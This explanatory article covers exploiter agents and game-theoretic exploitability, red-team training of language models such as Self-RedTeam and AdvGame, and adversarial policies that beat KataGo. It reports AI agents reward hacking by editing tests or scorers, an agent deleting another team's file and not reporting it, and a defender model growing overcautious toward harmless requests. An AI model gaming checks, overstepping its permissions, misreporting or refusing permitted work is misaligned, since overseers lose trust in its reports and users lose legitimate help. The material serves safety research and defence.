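# Using exploiter populations to find weaknesses in reward models and AI policies

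## What an exploiter is and why one opponent is not enough

An exploiter is an AI agent trained only to make one particular model, the target, fail. Researchers use exploiters to find a target's weaknesses before an attacker does, or before the target learns to rely on a flaw in its own training. The best-known exploiters come from DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a system for the video game StarCraft II, which trained its main players alongside agents meant only to expose their flaws. Researchers have since applied the idea to language models and to the models that score language models' answers during training.

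An exploiter doesn't need to be good at the task in general. A StarCraft exploiter that knows only one early attack might lose to every decent player except its target. If the target can't stop that attack, the exploiter has still found a weakness worth knowing about.

### Policies, rewards and reward hacking

An agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into an action or a probability for each possible action. A chess policy takes in a board position and outputs a move. A language model is also a policy, since it takes in the text so far and outputs the next piece of text. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make high-reward actions more likely.

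In a game, the reward is easy to define because the rules determine who wins. The agent also needs an opponent, and a simple way to provide one is self-play, in which the agent plays against itself, so its opponent improves as fast as it does. IBM researchers used self-play for backgammon in 1992, and DeepMind's AlphaZero later used it to reach superhuman strength in chess and Go.

Answers to questions do not come with a score, so developers of language models collect people's judgments of sample answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. The reward model can then score far more answers than people could read. For programming tasks, automated tests often provide the score instead. In both cases, training optimises a proxy reward, which is an imperfect measure of what people want. Reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward without the quality it is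 meant to measure.

Reward hacking is common. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the AI evaluation group METR, describes models that raised their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations.

How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. The security startup Gray Swan runs agents through 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which they cheat. In early December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the high end of the table, with Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. The confidence intervals are wide (Claude Opus 5.5 scored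 4.1%, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%), but not wide enough to explain a gap of sixty points. Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, counting overstepping a boundary as well as fooling a scorer. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

All 25 scenarios are traps that Gray Swan's staff set in advance. A score of 0.8% means that GPT-6.2 Astra rarely cheats in those scenarios. The score doesn't measure how the model would do against an opponent that searches for new traps and adapts its search to that model.

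### Best responses and exploitability

Game theory has a measure of how much damage such an opponent could do. In an invented example, a developer has three versions of a reward model, D1, D2 and D3 (D for defence). Attackers know three tricks, E1, E2 and E3, for getting a reward model to give a bad answer a good score. The table gives the attack success rate, which here means the share of attempts in which the trick works.

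| | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| E2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| E3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

This is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning the developer loses whatever the attacker gains. A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opponent. The best response to D1 is E2, which works nine times in ten. D1 almost always stops E1, but an attacker who has studied D1 won't use E1. E3 beats D2 at the same rate, and E1 beats D3, so whichever single defence the developer uses, the best response to it succeeds with probability 0.9.

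If the developer draws one of the three versions at random for each answer, with equal odds, an attacker who knows the odds but can't see the draw succeeds with E1 at a rate of (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.5. E2 and E3 have the same success rate. The developer can't reduce the attacker's best rate below 0.5 by changing the odds, because an attacker who picks evenly among the three tricks gets 0.5 against every version and therefore against any mixture of them.

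These two equal mixtures form a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by departing alone. A two-player zero-sum game may have several equilibria, but they all give the same payoff, the value of the game. Here the value is 0.5. Exploitability is how much more a defence concedes to its best response than an equilibrium defence would:

exploitability(D) = (the highest s(E, D) over all exploits E) − v

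where s(E, D) is the success rate of exploit E against defence D, and v is the value of the game. For D1 that is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. For the equal mixture it is zero. A coin toss between D1 and D2 lands in between: E3 beats it at a rate of 0.7, so its exploitability is 0.2.

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines the same quantity from the defender's side, as the value of the game minus what a policy earns against its best response. Published figures often combine both players, and a twofold difference between papers may come only from how they do so. Timbers and colleagues average over the players, while *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses "exploitability" for the sum. In the example, E1 and D1 each have an exploitability of 0.4, so the pair scores 0.4 as an average and 0.8 as a sum.

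The equal mixture has an exploitability of zero, which means only that no other mixture of these three defences has a better worst case. It still lets half of all attacks through. To get that rate below 0.5, the developer would have to build a fourth defence, D4.

A high exploitability score can also mislead. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both lose every game to their best response, so both are as exploitable as a program can be, even though the first is clearly the better player. They suggest also looking at how hard the exploit is to learn, for instance by measuring how much training the exploiter needs before it starts to win. That seems right, and it matters for safety work because a flaw that takes a month of computing to find is a different sort of problem from one that can be found in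 an afternoon.

### A strong opponent is not an exploiter

The usual way to rate game-playing agents is to have them play each other. Timbers and colleagues tested how much this method misses, using Leduc poker, a game small enough for a computer to calculate the exact best response to any policy. They trained an agent for 100,000 games with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then played it against a policy produced by CFR+, an algorithm that converges to the equilibrium.

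The A2C agent lost its matches by 0.72 a game, but against its exact best response it would lose about 2.39 a game, averaged over the two seats. By the second measure, it was slightly worse than a player who picks moves at random. Match results don't always mislead this badly. In Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, the two figures were much closer, at 0.655 and 0.79. But match results alone don't show whether the gap is large or small.

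A near-equilibrium player protects its own worst case. It benefits from a weak opponent's mistakes but doesn't specifically look for where that opponent is weakest, which is all an exploiter does. An exploiter can also ignore its own weaknesses, because the target is frozen while the exploiter trains and can't learn to take advantage of them.

### Why beating the latest opponent proves little

So one strong opponent is not enough. One exploiter isn't either, and here the trouble lies in the structure of the game.

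People tend to assume that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this assumption by defining a game as transitive if every agent has a rating and the result of any match is the difference between the two ratings. In such a game, the choice of training opponent doesn't affect which agent comes out best, because whatever raises an agent's score against one opponent raises it equally against all the others.

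Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example of a game where ratings can't describe which strategy beats which. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock, so rock would need a higher rating than scissors, scissors a higher rating than paper, and paper a higher rating than rock.

The table of exploits and defences is rock-paper-scissors in disguise. Subtract 0.5 from every entry, put the columns in the order D2, D3, D1, and the result is the rock-paper-scissors matrix that Balduzzi and colleagues print, multiplied by 0.4. What this does to a developer who patches against the latest attack is easy to trace:

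1. The developer deploys D1. An exploiter finds E2, which works at 0.9.
2. The developer switches to D2, which cuts E2 to 0.1. A new exploiter finds E3, which works at 0.9.
3. The developer switches to D3, which cuts E3 to 0.1. A third exploiter finds E1, again at 0.9.
4. The best defence against E1 is D1.

After three repairs, each of which cut the current attack from 0.9 to 0.1, the developer is back with the model from the first step. A chart that tracked only the latest exploit would show three successes in a row, even though the worst case stayed at 0.9 throughout.

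Self-play relies on the same assumption as this developer. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that it assumes an agent that beats its latest version also beats all the earlier ones, which may not be true in a non-transitive game. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), self-play provably converges to an equilibrium in games like chess, where both players see everything and one's gain is the other's loss, but in games with hidden information, such as poker, it can cycle and leave policies that are easy to exploit.

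Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of the kind they study splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part, and they note that few games are purely transitive or, like rock-paper-scissors, purely cyclic. Presumably some attacks on a reward model are better than others overall, and some repairs are improvements overall. A developer has to measure how much of the contest is cyclic, and can't do that with a single opponent.

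### What a population adds

The natural remedy is to keep the old exploiters and test each new defence against all of them. A developer who keeps E1, E2 and E3 can see that each defence can be exploited when used alone, and can then deploy a mixture of defences or develop a new one. One more refined method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), repeatedly solves a small game among the policies found so far and trains new best responses to the solution.

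But a population only reveals the weaknesses its members can exploit. Suppose the developer has found E1 and E3 but not E2. Against those two, D1 never concedes more than 0.5, while D2 and D3 each concede 0.9. The developer therefore ships D1, which is highly vulnerable to E2. More testing with E1 and E3 would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that in a finite population, an agent that looks clearly worse than the rest may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully seen.

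An exploiter that learns by trial and error reaches, at best, something close to the true best response. Bighashdel and colleagues explain that an approximate best response gives only a lower bound on how much a player could gain. If a trained exploiter beats the target 60% of the time, the target's worst case is at least that bad. If the exploiter fails, the target may be sound, or the exploiter may have been too weak or had too little training. Bighashdel and colleagues cite the term "resource-bounded" equilibrium for when a search finds no better response for any player. It means that the search, with the computing power available, failed to show that the strategies were not an equilibrium.

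A missing row is easy to spot in a table of nine numbers. For a real reward model, nobody has the full table, and the list of possible exploits has no known end. It is unclear whether a population of exploiters can find such a model's weaknesses systematically or finds only the ones that are easiest to learn. It is also unclear how anyone would know if the population had found them all.

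## Defining the game: what counts as a win and who judges it

The invented table of tricks and defences gave a success rate for every pairing, as though it were obvious whether a trick had worked. With a language model's answer, that is often a matter of judgment, so before training an exploiter, a developer has to decide what counts as a failure and who will judge it. The exploiter will then look for whatever that decision rewards, including answers it rewards by mistake.

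### Who plays, and with what moves

An exploiter targeting a language model usually writes prompts for the model to answer, while one targeting a reward model writes answers for the model to score. A language model also writes answers for a reward model to score during ordinary training, so it might come across the same flaws that the exploiter finds.

The developer also limits what the exploiter may change. Research on image classifiers typically limits the size of the change, so that a photograph of a cat still looks like one. Text has no equally simple measure. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) start their attacker from a seed request and reward it for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless. Without such a rule, an attacker that is rewarded for provoking refusals of harmless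 requests could just write a harmful request, which the target would be right to refuse.

The target can stay frozen or learn alongside the exploiter. A frozen target gives a cleaner measurement, since any rise in the exploiter's success comes from changes in the exploiter, and the result applies to the model that the developer plans to ship. A learning target fixes weaknesses as it trains, but exploits found earlier may not apply to the current model. Learning targets also seem to keep attackers' tactics more varied. Liu and colleagues found that attackers facing a fixed defender narrowed to far fewer tactics.

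### Why a high proxy reward is not enough

An exploiter that beats a chess program has indisputably found a weakness. But when a judge model declares that an exploiter has beaten a language model, either the language model failed or the judge made a mistake.

Reward models add another difficulty. An exploiter trained only to get a high score from a reward model is doing what every language model does in training, and it may end up writing good answers. Take three answers to the same question, each with a proxy reward from the reward model and a score from a referee, both between 0 and 1:

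| Answer | Proxy | Referee | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The proxy alone picks A, a good answer that the reward model is right to like. Looking for the lowest referee score picks C, a bad answer that the reward model already marks down. Only the gap picks B, the bad answer that the reward model takes for a good one. So the exploiter's payoff for an answer y should be something like

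payoff(y) = proxy(y) − referee(y)

with both scores on a common scale. Many reward models output numbers with no fixed range, and subtracting a referee's score from one of those means nothing until the developer has rescaled them.

Using the gap creates two problems. First, the referee can be wrong. Suppose it gives 0.05 to an excellent answer D, which the reward model scores at 0.92. The gap is 0.87, so the exploiter is rewarded more for D than for B, although the flaw is in the referee. A developer who used D to correct the reward model would train it to give good answers low scores. Second, A still has a higher proxy reward than B, so training won't push a language model that can write A towards B. The danger comes on hard questions, where the model can't write A and B is the best-scoring answer it can write.

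Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, found a similar problem in attacks on image classifiers. An attacker wants the classifier to pick the wrong class, but whether it does so changes in jumps, so gradient-based training can't optimise it directly. Attackers usually maximise a smooth loss instead, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the correct class. Suppose there are ten classes and an attacker can choose between two altered pictures. For the first, the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one rival 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. For the second, it gives the correct class 0.49 and a rival 0.51. Only the second picture fools the classifier, but the first has the higher loss, about 2.21 against 0.71. An attacker that maximises the loss therefore picks the first picture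 and reports no failure.

Robey and colleagues instead reward the attacker for the margin by which a wrong class outscores the right one, while the defender still minimises the smooth loss. Their attack matched the strongest existing one on the classifiers they tested. The underlying contest over classification errors is still zero-sum, and the two sides' payoffs differ only because each side needs a different proxy for those errors.

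### Choosing a referee

The obvious way to judge programming and research tasks is with hidden tests. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes tasks with two scorers. The agent can read one and, in some settings, edit it. The other runs in an isolated container and recomputes the result on data that the agent can't reach. Because hidden data stops being useful once it leaks, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) keeps part of its test data and grading code behind an access agreement.

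Hidden tests may help less than expected in detecting cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared them with a language model judge and a check for edits to the test files, and verified the methods against human review. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, but hidden tests improved detection only minimally. One likely reason is that an honest but faulty program also fails hidden tests, so a failure doesn't prove that the agent cheated.

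| Referee | Cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Cheap to run, expensive to write | Anything the tests don't cover, and the difference between cheating and honest error |
| People | Slow and expensive | Persuasive wrong answers, and errors that take expertise to spot |
| Disagreement among several reward models | Cheap once the models exist | Mistakes that all the models share |
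| A stronger model | Moderate, rising with the amount of evidence it reads | Ambiguous cases, and answers that exploit its own habits |

Even human judges share some blind spots with the target. If people tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a reward model trained on their judgments will learn to prefer it too. The gap between their scores is then close to zero, so the exploiter gets almost no reward for finding the flaw. Measuring disagreement among reward models fails in the same way if they all learned from the same comparisons. It also can't show which model is right.

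A combination of referees seems better than any single one. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, gives two judge models the agent's final code, a record of the files it read and wrote and its calls to the scorer, and recomputed scores on public and held-out data. The judges can then see how the agent got its score and whether the score holds up.

### Reward hacking without an attacker

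Reward hacking in training doesn't need an adversary, although the terms "exploiter" and "referee" suggest one. A user who tricks a chatbot into giving harmful instructions is an adversary, but a training algorithm raises whatever reward the developers specified. If an answer that games the tests scores as well as an honest one, training reinforces it. On this view, reward hacking is misspecification, because the algorithm has found a real maximum of the reward but people dislike the behavior that achieves it.

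If that's right, an exploiter can show where the proxy and the referee disagree, but it can't supply the missing information about what people want. That information has to come from the referee, through data the proxy never saw, access to the agent's actions, or human decisions about new cases. A second reward model trained on the same comparisons as the proxy adds little, however long the exploiter trains against it.

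Sometimes nobody has enough information to judge whether a behavior is a hack. Suppose a developer asks an agent to speed up a program, and the agent makes it very fast on common inputs but slower on rare ones. Whether that is a hack depends on what the developer meant, which the instructions may not make clear. A referee that must answer yes or no will answer more or less arbitrarily, and the exploiter will learn from those answers as readily as from sound ones. It would be better to let the referee mark such cases as unresolved and return them to the people who wrote the instructions.

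But missing information doesn't explain everything. We can tell that editing the test file is cheating without a complete theory of human preferences, and the judge that Gabor and colleagues tested could recognise clear cases. In cases like that, the information exists, but the developers haven't built it into the reward. Putting it in the prompt isn't enough to stop reward hacking. When *BAITBENCH* added a validity rule to the prompt, the share of GPT-5.4's runs with reward hacking fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. For a Claude Opus agent, it fell only from 78.9% to 73.3%, a change within the margin of error.

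### Are the two sides' interests exactly opposed?

The game in the invented table was zero-sum. That's a natural way to model an attack, and it gives the developer a guarantee.

Liu and colleagues prove that in an idealised version of their system, Self-RedTeam, the defender answers every prompt safely at a Nash equilibrium. In this game, an attacker writes prompts and a defender answers them. A reward model scores an unsafe answer at −1, a plain refusal at 0, and any other safe answer at 0 or more. The defender maximises the score and the attacker minimises it. Suppose some prompt still drew an unsafe answer at equilibrium. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the score at −1, so the equilibrium score couldn't be higher than −1. But the defender could score 0 by refusing everything, so it would gain by switching, which is impossible at an equilibrium.

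The theorem is correct but weaker than it seems. "Safe" means safe according to the reward model, so the guarantee doesn't rule out unsafe responses that the reward model misses. A defender that refuses everything also satisfies the conclusion. Liu and colleagues point out that the theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training will reach one. In training, they also reward correct formatting and keeping the seed's intent, and they treat these rewards as constraints on the players so that the core game stays zero-sum.

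Self-RedTeam uses one set of weights for both attacker and defender, which has practical advantages. The attacker improves along with the defender, the developer stores and updates only one model, and Liu and colleagues' runs averaged two to four hours on four H200 graphics processors. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024) had already used one model in both roles in a word game. It generated matches with a frozen copy of the model and held one side fixed while updating the other.

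In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) disagree with both choices. They argue that the attacker and defender don't have exactly opposed interests and that the two roles need separate weights. Their system is called AdvGame.

AdvGame avoids a zero-sum game on the grounds that it makes the attacker's job too easy. The defender is meant to comply with harmless requests and "deflect" harmful ones, which means offering safe, related information without giving the user what they asked for. If the attacker gains whenever the defender loses, it can win by making the defender produce nonsense, which is neither compliance nor deflection. The defender then gets little practice against real attacks. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. Nonsense is bad for both sides, so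 the game isn't zero-sum.

This is a good argument about AdvGame's own judge, but it applies less well to Self-RedTeam, whose classifier records whether an answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal. If the defender answers a harmless request with nonsense, and the classifier labels it harmless and not a refusal, the defender gets full reward and the attacker gains nothing. That payoff has a different weakness, because it gives the defender no reason to write well. Liu and colleagues saw conversational quality fall in some runs and mixed in ordinary training examples to restore it.

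Giving up the zero-sum payoff also has a drawback, because a strong attacker in a zero-sum game gives some idea of how badly the defender can do. AdvGame's attacker is not rewarded for provoking nonsense, so it will not look for prompts that provoke it. A developer worried about such prompts would have to train another exploiter with a different payoff.

Paulus and colleagues argue against sharing weights between the attacker and defender. They say that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender, and that with shared weights, training for one role can interfere with the other. The interference is plausible, since Liu and colleagues had to normalise the training signal separately for each role, a step they call critical. But Self-RedTeam's shared-weight defenders resist most attacks better than the original models do, even in Paulus and colleagues'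 tests, so "necessarily unsafe" is too strong if it means that such a model can't resist attacks. Someone who could reproduce the attacker's instructions might still get the shared model to write attacks.

### How AdvGame works and what it achieved

Each player in AdvGame has its own objective:

attacker: maximise E[R_att] − β · KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ref)

defender: maximise E[R_def] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here ρ and π are the attacker's and defender's policies, and E[R] is a player's average reward. KL measures how far a policy has moved from its starting point, and β sets the penalty for moving, which keeps both models writing readable text. The game would be zero-sum if R_att were equal to −R_def. A round of training goes as follows:

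1. The attacker receives a seed request with a label, harmful or harmless, and writes two disguised versions of it.
2. A judge model checks that each version keeps the seed's intent. An unfaithful version can never beat a faithful one.
3. The defender, which sees neither the seed nor the label, answers each faithful version twice.
4. The judge compares the two answers to each version and picks the one that better complies or deflects, depending on the label. The defender learns to prefer the winner.
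5. The judge then compares the winning answers across the two versions by the opposite standard, and the attacker learns to prefer the version that did better. Because the judge uses only winning answers here, the attacker in effect trains against a slightly improved defender.

The third disagreement with Self-RedTeam is over the use of comparisons. Paulus and colleagues argue that language models are poor at scoring a single answer accurately and better at picking the better of two. Under AdvGame's published prompt, the judge still gives a score from 0 to 10, but it sees both answers at once.

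They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, two small open-weight models, for up to 48 hours on 16 H200 processors. The ordinary Llama model refused to write attacks, so for the Llama attacker they used a version with its safety training removed. The table gives attack success rates, the percentage of harmful test cases in which the model gave a harmful answer. HarmBench, WildJailbreak and DAN are fixed sets of attack prompts here, while PAIR and GCG adapt their attacks to the model under test.

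| Model and attack | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 |
| Qwen, WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 |
| Qwen, PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 |
| Qwen, GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 |
| Llama, HarmBench | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| Llama, WildJailbreak | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| Llama, DAN | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |

AdvGame does much better on most of these tests. On Qwen, it has no advantage over Self-RedTeam against GCG, which builds its attacks from often unreadable strings that AdvGame's attacker never practises. The Llama defender also became overcautious, complying with 69.9% of harmless requests written to look like attacks, down from 98.8%. General ability held up well, and both AdvGame models beat the originals on ArenaHard, a test of answer quality. The attacker is also useful on its own. Given ten attempts per test case, it broke the original Qwen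 model in 55.6% of cases, compared with 45.0% for PAIR and 61.6% for GCG.

It's much less clear that the nonzero-sum payoff caused the improvement. Paulus and colleagues removed several parts of the system in turn and measured the effect on Qwen. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 30.8% when the judge scored answers one at a time instead of comparing them in pairs. It rose to 49.5% when the current models generated the training text instead of running averages of their weights, and to 16.6% when the attacker learned only the required format and not how to break the defender. No experiment changed only the payoff or only the sharing of weights. The variant closest to Self-RedTeam keeps AdvGame's payoff and separate weights but learns from individual scores. It let through 14.9% of HarmBench attacks, slightly fewer than Self-RedTeam's 16.8%, and 22.3% of WildJailbreak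 attacks, clearly fewer than Self-RedTeam's 41.1%. For these small models, the experiments give good evidence for comparing answers in pairs and averaging weights, but the case against zero-sum games and shared weights still rests mostly on argument.

The experiments also show why a developer shouldn't trust the training judge's scores. One-at-a-time scoring produced better-looking reward curves during training than paired comparisons did, but a worse finished defender. Paulus and colleagues caught this because they used a different model, GPT-4o, to judge the safety tests. A 7-billion-parameter judge also gave higher rewards than a 32-billion-parameter one, which they read as a possible sign of reward hacking.

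### When the payoff is wrong

A bad payoff can also produce a convincing but false result about robustness. In *UC-PSRO*, Jiang (2026) simulated a drone swarm, Blue, trying to reach an objective defended by an opponent, Red. Jiang trained one Blue policy with PSRO against a growing population of Red policies, and another only against a fixed, scripted Red. Jiang then froze each Blue policy and trained a new Red exploiter against it. At first the PSRO policy seemed about ten times less exploitable.

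Both policies learned to stay at a safe distance rather than attempt the mission. The reward penalised drones for entering the area where Red could detect them, even when Red couldn't yet shoot them, and it gave nothing for completing the mission. The drones also had no information about where the objective was. The tenfold advantage reflected small differences in how the two policies kept their distance.

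The zero-sum payoff made the flaw harder to see. Jiang had defined Red's reward as the negative of Blue's, which makes it possible to solve the small game among policies exactly, but also means that every error in Blue's reward is an error in the exploiter's. Blue earned nothing for completing the mission, so Red earned nothing for preventing it, and no amount of exploiter training would have exposed the problem.

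Jiang noticed it because the success rate was exactly zero for every learned method and every random seed. Longer training didn't help. Jiang then gave the drones the direction of the objective, added rewards for reaching it, limited the penalty to areas where Red could shoot, and lowered the share of drones that had to arrive together from 50% to 30%. With the corrected reward, new Red exploiters earned an average of −0.39 ± 1.08 against the policy trained on the scripted opponent and +0.24 ± 0.31 against the PSRO policy. A lower number means a less exploitable policy, so the PSRO policy's advantage had disappeared and, if anything, slightly reversed.

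Even the corrected comparison is weak evidence about which training method is more robust, because the full PSRO system still completed the mission in at most 1% of trials and each exploiter trained for only 80 updates.

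## Training one exploiter against a fixed target

Jiang tested the drone policies by freezing each one and training a new opponent against it. Every population method repeats that step many times.

Training two agents at once is difficult because each agent's opponent keeps changing. If the target stays frozen, the exploiter can treat it as part of the environment, like the weather or the slope of the ground. In a two-player game, the next state depends on the current state s, the exploiter's action a and the target's action b. When the target's policy π is fixed, its action can be folded into the way the world responds:

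T_exploiter(s, a) = T(s, a, b), with b drawn from π(· | s)

Here T gives the probabilities of the possible next states. With the target fixed, the exploiter faces a single-player problem that any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can work on. A perfect solution is exactly a best response to the target. For a frozen reward model, the exploiter's action is an answer and its reward is the gap between the proxy's score and the referee's.

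In practice the work goes roughly like this:

1. Save a copy of the target, including any settings that affect its behavior, and stop it from learning.
2. Choose the exploiter's starting weights and decide what it may find out about the target.
3. Let the two play, reward the exploiter for winning, and update only the exploiter.
4. If the exploiter never wins, start it on a weaker version of the target and move to stronger versions as it improves.
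5. Freeze both and play new games at several strengths of the target, including the strength that people will use.
6. Test the exploiter against ordinary opponents. If it loses to players whom the target beats, it has found a specific weakness and hasn't just become a better player.

### Robots that fall over

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to simulated robots that compete in simple sports. Other researchers had already trained the targets by self-play for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps. The exploiters trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many. They had only black-box access, meaning they could play against the targets but couldn't inspect their networks. Each exploiter got a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or a tie, and took about eight hours to train on four processor cores.

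In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line and a second humanoid tries to block it. A blocker trained by self-play won 47% of games. The exploiter won 86% without standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker's position from the runner. The blinded runner beat the exploiter 99% of the time but did worse against the normal blocker, which now won 78% of games. So the exploiter had been winning through what the runner saw, not by getting in its way. Unusual behavior alone wasn't enough to win, since opponents that moved at random or didn't move at all won less than 1% of the time in this game.

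The attack didn't always work. In humanoid sumo, where a player that falls over loses, the exploiter learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One target fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the exploiter won only 62% and 45% of games, less than normal opponents did. The attack also performed poorly in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the attack is weaker when fewer numbers describe the exploiter's body (15 for the four-legged robot, 24 for the humanoid). This explanation fits the results, but the two kinds of robot differ in other ways too.

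### KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested whether strong targets also fail like this by attacking KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses it to look ahead. KataGo plays better with more search, which is measured in "visits" per move. With no search it plays about as well as a top-100 European player, and with 4,096 visits it is much stronger than any human.

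Wang and colleagues call their training method victim-play. The exploiter plays against a frozen KataGo and trains only on its own turns, because the goal is to beat KataGo, not imitate it. They also had to change the tree search, since self-play programs model the opponent as a copy of themselves, which is wrong when the two players are so different. On KataGo's turns, their search uses KataGo's own network to choose the move. This requires gray-box access, meaning the exploiter can run the network on any position but can't read its weights.

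The exploiter's network started from random weights, so at first it lost almost every game. It could still learn from losses because KataGo's training code, which Wang and colleagues reused, also trains a network to predict details such as which player will own each point on the board. They also started the exploiter against an older version of KataGo, from about a quarter of the way through its training, and moved to a later version whenever the exploiter won more than half its games.

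The exploiter won 99.9% of games against the latest KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass while the exploiter was ahead on points, then passed too, which ends the game. Wang and colleagues had turned off KataGo's features for human-style play, so it wasn't following a human convention about finished games, and it lost under rules it had trained on.

They then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and trained a new exploiter. Its curriculum had 28 stages, with eleven versions of KataGo playing without search and then the latest version playing with more and more search, up to 131,072 visits. This exploiter lures KataGo into building a ring of stones, surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The trick also works on the ordinary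 KataGo, which is free to pass:

| KataGo's visits per move | Exploiter's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The 72% win rate comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%, but it is clearly not zero. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer, so more search isn't a practical defence.

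The exploiter is a bad Go player. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It played over 2,300 games on a public Go server and ranked at about beginner level. But a Go expert on the team learned its strategy by studying its games and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on that server. So the weakness was real and fairly general, and exploiting it didn't require querying KataGo's network.

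### What the choices change

Starting an exploiter from random weights requires no access to the target's weights. It also avoids the risk that an exploiter that starts as a copy of the target may just become a slightly better version of it. The starting weights also affect which weakness the exploiter finds. When Wang and colleagues started an exploiter from an early KataGo network, it learned a third trick, which was to set up positions where any move loses stones, so the right choice is to pass. This worked only on the version of the target that they had barred from passing.

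Training an exploiter from a new starting point improves the odds of finding a new weakness but doesn't guarantee it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on examples of the ring trick. Exploiters that started from finished ring-trick exploiters found new variants of that trick. One that started from a much earlier stage of exploiter training instead learned to make KataGo give away two stones for nothing, and won 91% of games at 512 visits. But an exploiter trained from the same early starting point against a different target found the ring trick again.

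The exploiter's win rate depends heavily on how accurately it predicts the target's moves. Wang and colleagues' standard search assumes that KataGo plays its network's moves without looking ahead. Another version uses more compute to rerun KataGo's own search for each prediction. Against KataGo with 8 visits, the passing exploiter won 15% of games with the standard search and 88% with the more accurate version, with the same weights and nothing else changed. At 16 visits, it won only 8% even with the more accurate version.

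The effect of a curriculum can be just as large. Timbers and colleagues trained exploiters against two versions of AlphaZero at Go, each using 800 search simulations per move. Without a curriculum, the exploiters won about 20% of games against one version and 40% against the other. Timbers and colleagues then used a curriculum that started with one simulation per move and increased the number in steps to 800, and they reported a win rate of around 90%. Wang and colleagues interpret the same experiment as showing a 90% win rate against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 simulations, which is still well above the 40% achieved without a curriculum.

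An exploiter's training budget is easiest to interpret as a share of the target's. The passing exploiter used 0.13% of KataGo's training compute, and the ring exploiter used 14%. The share can be very different when measured in time steps, games or compute. The ring exploiter played less than 2% as many games as KataGo did in training, but many of them were against a KataGo that searched deeply, which takes a lot of compute.

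Knowing when to stop is harder. Gleave and colleagues stopped when more training brought little improvement. Tseng and colleagues, in a series of repeated attacks, stopped when the exploiter won most games at a chosen level of search or used up a fixed budget. Here is how the ring exploiter did against the no-passing KataGo at 4,096 visits as its training went on:

| Share of KataGo's training compute | Exploiter's win rate |
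|---|---|
| 4.7% | 64.6% |
| 7.6% | 94.0% |
| 14.0% | 95.7% |

Against KataGo at this strength, the exploiter hardly improved over the last half of its training budget. It probably improved more against a KataGo that searched deeper, since it was training against deeper search by then.

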